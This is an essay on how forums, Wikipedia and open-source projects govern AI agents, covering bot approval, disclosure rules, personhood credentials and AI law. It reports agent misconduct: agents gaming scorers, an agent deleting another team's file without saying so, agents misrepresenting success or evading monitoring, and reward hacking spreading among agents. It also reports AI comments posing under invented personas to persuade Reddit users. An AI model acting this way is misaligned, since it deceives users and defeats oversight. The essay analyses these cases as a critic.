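Wikipedia also limits which tasks bots may do, based on how much judgement each task needs. Unsupervised bots generally may not correct spelling or grammar, because they can't handle every exception, such as a deliberate misspelling in a quotation. The community can waive a restriction where it accepts a known rate of mistakes, as it does for bots that revert vandalism. This accepted rate is similar to the policy cap Jabarian and Imas propose for detectors, but it applies to mistakes in the bot's own work.

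The policy also has a conduct rule for people. If someone makes fast, large-scale edits with errors that an attentive person would have avoided, it is "irrelevant" whether a bot, a script or an unaided person made them. The edits have to stop, or the editor may be blocked. Editing quickly is not an offence in itself. An editor accused of using a bot therefore doesn't need to prove they are human if the edits are fine, and proving it doesn't excuse bad edits.

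In March 2026, the system was applied to an AI agent, TomWikiAssist, after an editor noticed several of its articles. According to ForkLog, the agent admitted to being an AI as soon as the editor asked, and Ilyas Lebleu blocked it as an unapproved bot. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* quotes the agent's blog post about the block: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair". In the post, the agent maintained that its edits were accurate and objected to editors asking whether its operator had told it to make them. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent had also filed a conduct complaint against human editors.

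Lebleu only had to show that the agent lacked approval, which anyone could check, not that the articles were bad or sounded like an AI. The policy makes the operator responsible, so editors need to know what that person asked for. The question about the operator's instructions was therefore relevant to the rules, though the agent's post suggested it was a distraction from them. Wikipedia banned most AI-generated article text later that month, so a similar agent would now have trouble getting approval to write articles.

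### Rules that make a person answer for the code

Many open-source projects now accept AI-written code only if a person takes responsibility for it. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a widely used numerical computing library, requires contributors to understand and explain their code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. They must name any AI tools they used and say which parts the AI generated. They may use AI to translate or correct their messages to the developers, but not to write them. An agent may write code, but a person must check and submit it.

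Matplotlib's *Contributing guide*, as it stood in June 2026, is stricter in some ways. It bars bots and agents from submitting code or commenting, and tells people not to use AI for problems they couldn't solve without it. It also warns that maintainers will reject low-value contributions they believe are AI-generated.

| | Wikipedia's bot policy | NumPy and Matplotlib |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent contribute unsupervised? | Yes, with approval for each task | No |
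| Who answers for mistakes? | The operator named on the bot's page | The person who submits the code |
| What happens first? | An application and usually a trial | The person checks the code and discloses AI use |
| Is there a limit on volume? | Normally 20 edits a minute | Matplotlib asks newcomers to finish one submission before starting another |

The difference is partly due to the kind of work. A Wikipedia bot often repeats one narrow task thousands of times, so a short trial is a good guide to how it will behave later. Each code change is different, and a bot that fixed ten bugs correctly could still break something when fixing the eleventh. Approving an agent once would therefore save a software project less work than it saves Wikipedia.

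SunPy's *AI Usage*, for a solar physics library, accepts responsible use of AI tools but asks people not to send fully automated submissions. The Carpentries' *Generative AI Contributions Policy* bars agents from the organisation, which teaches coding and data skills. If maintainers think a contribution breaks the policy, they can use its suggested reply to ask for changes, an explanation or human review, which gives a wrongly suspected person an easy way to respond. silx's *Policy on generative AI* forbids any AI use on the project's easy tasks, because their value lies in a person learning from them.

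This last rule is the hardest to enforce. Maintainers can be certain when they turn away a declared agent, but a student who pastes in a chatbot's solution looks like any other newcomer. If maintainers act on suspicion, they face all the problems of stylistic evidence again. Asking the student to explain the solution would at least serve the task's purpose, since an honest student might learn from the conversation.

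Python's *Guidelines for using AI tools* come closer to a pure conduct rule. Maintainers of the programming language may close unhelpful submissions "regardless of whether AI tools were used or not", and may block people who repeatedly send them. Members of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, debated the same choice in February 2026, when they voted on whether to copy matplotlib's policy. Jehudi (2026) proposed letting the project ban people whose agents posted low-value contributions, instead of banning agents outright. This wording would have allowed good automated work, but maintainers would have had to review the work to judge its quality.

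A ban on declared agents also gives operators a reason to hide them. Suppose that contributing is worth *B* to an operator, that a project catches a hidden agent with probability *q*, and that getting caught costs the operator *S*. Hiding the agent is then worth

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qS*.

If the project rejects every declared agent, operators gain nothing by declaring, so hiding is the better choice whenever *q* is below *B* / (*B* + *S*). If *S* equals *B*, the project would have to catch at least half of all hidden agents to deter their operators. If the project instead approves agents through a process that places a burden *C* on the operator, declaring is the better choice whenever *C* is less than *q*(*B* + *S*). With *S* still equal to *B* and a 10 percent chance of getting caught, that burden could be up to a fifth of the benefit.

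An anonymous operator can open a new account, which makes *S* close to zero, so almost no ban deters them. Naming the operator raises *S* because the penalty then also applies to that person's next account. Not every operator calculates like this. MJ Rathbun's operator declared that it was an AI even though matplotlib didn't accept agents, perhaps because the experiment was meant to show what an AI could do.

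### Does being an AI predict bad conduct?

A project could defend a ban on agents by arguing that they behave worse than people. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, how badly agents behave seems to depend heavily on the model. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

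In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and didn't report the deletion. The figures below for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), and the figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal.

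| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and Google's models alone range from 8 to 63 percent. So if a forum knows only that an account is an AI, it can't tell much about how likely the account is to cheat. It would also need to know the model, which it usually can't find out. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so even an honest answer about which model was running could have been wrong within days.

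Models with the same average can also behave very differently. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent, as would one that cheated in 4 percent of runs in every scenario. A forum whose work resembled that one scenario would have a serious problem with the first model and a very small one with the second.

More importantly, the tests measure how often agents cheat when cheating can make a task look complete, not how often they post the spam, false advice and harassment that worry forum moderators. They also don't compare AI agents with people. To justify treating AI authorship as a warning sign, a forum would need to know that AI posts are harmful more often than human ones. If 2 percent of human posts were harmful, and agents posted harmful content as often as they cheat in these tests, an agent's post would be between 0.4 and 31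 times as likely to be harmful as a person's, depending on the model.

Real coding work provides slightly closer evidence. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents. An agent seriously misrepresented its success in about 2 percent of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2 percent. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work. The rate of serious misrepresentation is a good reason for projects to want a person to check the result. But these sessions also lack a human comparison, and most of the agents' work was for people who had asked for it.

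An agent's surroundings can affect its behaviour as much as its model does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on problems they could solve honestly or by tricking an automated check. Where they knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33 percent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94 percent did. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

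In experiments on teams of agents with a shared record of their work, rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. Most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and 34 percent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. If agents on a forum respond to examples the same way, a moderator should remove a bad automated post instead of leaving it up with a warning. These results don't show whether this happens in a thread where people write most of the posts.

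The operator's instructions also affect an agent's conduct, as the SOUL.md file probably did in the matplotlib case. To predict how an agent will behave, a forum would learn more from the agent's operator, instructions and record on the site than from the fact that it is an AI. Wikipedia asks for much of this information in its approval process.

### When nobody declares the AI

All these arrangements depend on operators telling the truth. TomWikiAssist's operator did not try to hide that it was an AI agent, and ForkLog quotes a comment that editors were "very fortunate", because others prefer not to reveal that they are agents.

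Researchers linked to the University of Zurich showed how easy it is to hide AI authorship. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran accounts that posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The community banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers told its moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

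In some of the comments, the AI claimed personal experience it could not have had, posing on different accounts as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used a model to estimate the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and the AI then tailored its argument to that person. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments changed people's minds at three to six times the usual human rate, and that no user had publicly suggested that AI wrote them. After strong criticism from Reddit and the community, they never formally published the paper. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher.

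A rule requiring AI accounts to declare themselves didn't help, because the researchers ignored it. A conduct rule against inventing personal experiences would have covered the worst comments, whether an AI or a person wrote them. But moderators would have struggled to enforce that too, since they can't reasonably ask everyone who mentions a rape for proof. Even a perfect detector would only have shown that an AI produced the wording, which could also be true of a real victim who asked a chatbot for help with their English.

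The moderators could complain to the university once they knew who was responsible, and the university could act. They would have had no such recourse against an anonymous operator who never came forward.

People can also falsely declare themselves to be AI agents. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people posing as bots. A person who wants to avoid blame for a cruel post may say that an agent wrote it. Making operators responsible for everything their agents post removes most of the advantage of that claim.

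### Verifying that there is a person

A site can ask people to prove they are people instead of asking AI accounts to declare themselves. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work without revealing anyone's name to the site. An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, checks that someone is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. It might do this in person, with an identity document, or with a scan of the face or iris. The person's phone or computer then stores a secret digital key.

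When the person joins a forum, the device uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid key without revealing which one. It also creates a pseudonym that works only on that forum. The forum can tell if someone tries to open a second account with the same credential, but it can't match the pseudonym to the person's accounts elsewhere. In a well-designed system, even the issuer can't see where people use their credentials.

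Requiring each account to belong to a different verified person makes large numbers of fake accounts more expensive. Someone who wants 1,000 accounts has to persuade 1,000 people to lend their credentials. If each person charged $10, that would cost $10,000, compared with almost nothing on a site that only asks for an email address. The requirement would do much less to stop someone from posting a single good AI answer from a new account.

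A credential proves that a person opened the account, but not that they write its posts. Even if the new member who answered the question about the wireless connection had proved they were human, the regulars would not know whether the member had pasted the answer from a chatbot. Verified people can also hand their accounts to agents. The credential does give the site a person to hold responsible for the account, which matplotlib didn't have, but only if the site can impose a penalty that the person can't avoid by getting another credential.

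Reddit announced a more limited system in March 2026. It asks accounts whose activity looks automated to confirm that a person is behind them, and labels bots that openly provide a service. People can confirm with a passkey, unlocked on their own device with a fingerprint, face scan or code, or through outside services that check more thoroughly. A passkey shows that someone can unlock a device, but not that they have only one account. Reddit doesn't ban AI-written posts across the site, though communities can set their own rules.

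The Zurich researchers would probably have passed a check like this. They told the moderators they had reviewed every comment before posting it, so a person was available to unlock a device. A strict limit of one account per person would have hindered them more, because they used many more personas than a small team could have registered.

Reddit's approach reduces the harm from wrong suspicions. Suppose a site has 100,000 accounts, 5,000 of them agents, and its software flags 1 percent of the human accounts and 90 percent of the agents. The site would ask 950 people and the operators of 4,500 agents to verify. If nine in ten of those people complete the check, only 95 would lose their accounts, whereas all 950 would lose them if the site closed every flagged account at once. But if operators complete the check for half of the flagged agents, 2,250 flagged agents stay, along with the 500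 the software missed, and the agents that passed look more trustworthy than before.

Those 95 people are unlikely to be a random group. Some may have an old phone, no valid identity document, or a disability that makes a face scan difficult. Others may not want to give biometric data to any company, or may live under a government they would not trust to issue a credential. A site that requires verification from everyone would exclude many more such people than one that requires it only when an account looks automated.

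Some AI models can already name authors from their prose, and verification adds another risk for people who write under a pseudonym. A leak of Reddit usernames alone may reveal little, but a leak that linked them to passports could endanger people who write about abuse or criticise their government. The zero-knowledge design reduces this risk by never giving the site a name. The simplest alternative, uploading an identity document to each site, creates records linking accounts to identities that someone could steal.

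Limiting each person to one credential also makes wrong bans more serious. Someone wrongly banned for using AI can now usually open a new account, though the rules may forbid it. If the forum recognises their credential when they return, the ban is permanent. A host that verifies people therefore needs a better appeal process and a higher standard of proof than one that doesn't.

### What the law requires people to disclose

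Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is already obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output as AI-generated in a way that software can detect. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule. The rule exempts tools that only help with standard editing, so the law distinguishes between generating content and polishing it, as many forums try to.

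Anyone who uses AI to publish text informing the public about matters of public interest has a separate duty to disclose that an AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if its editor has checked it. NumPy's policy also allows AI-written work if a person takes responsibility for it, but still requires disclosure.

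The EU AI Act does little about the ordinary forum member who pastes in a chatbot's answer, because its duties for users of AI don't cover personal, non-professional activity. It applies more clearly to an agent that posts by itself. The agent's provider may have to ensure that it identifies itself, and Article 50, which sets this duty, applies to open-source software too. But people can easily change software they run on their own computers, and a regulator would have to find out who had changed it before enforcing the rule.

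California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account on which people make none or almost none of the posts. It applies only to sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States.

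MJ Rathbun would not have broken the California law, since it openly identified itself as an AI and was not selling anything or seeking votes. The law probably would not have covered the Zurich comments, because their purpose was to change opinions in a discussion. Nor does it require the home computing forum to label an AI-written answer about a wireless connection. But if an undisclosed bot on a much larger site falsely claimed that only one company's repair service could fix the laptop, the bot's operator could be liable.
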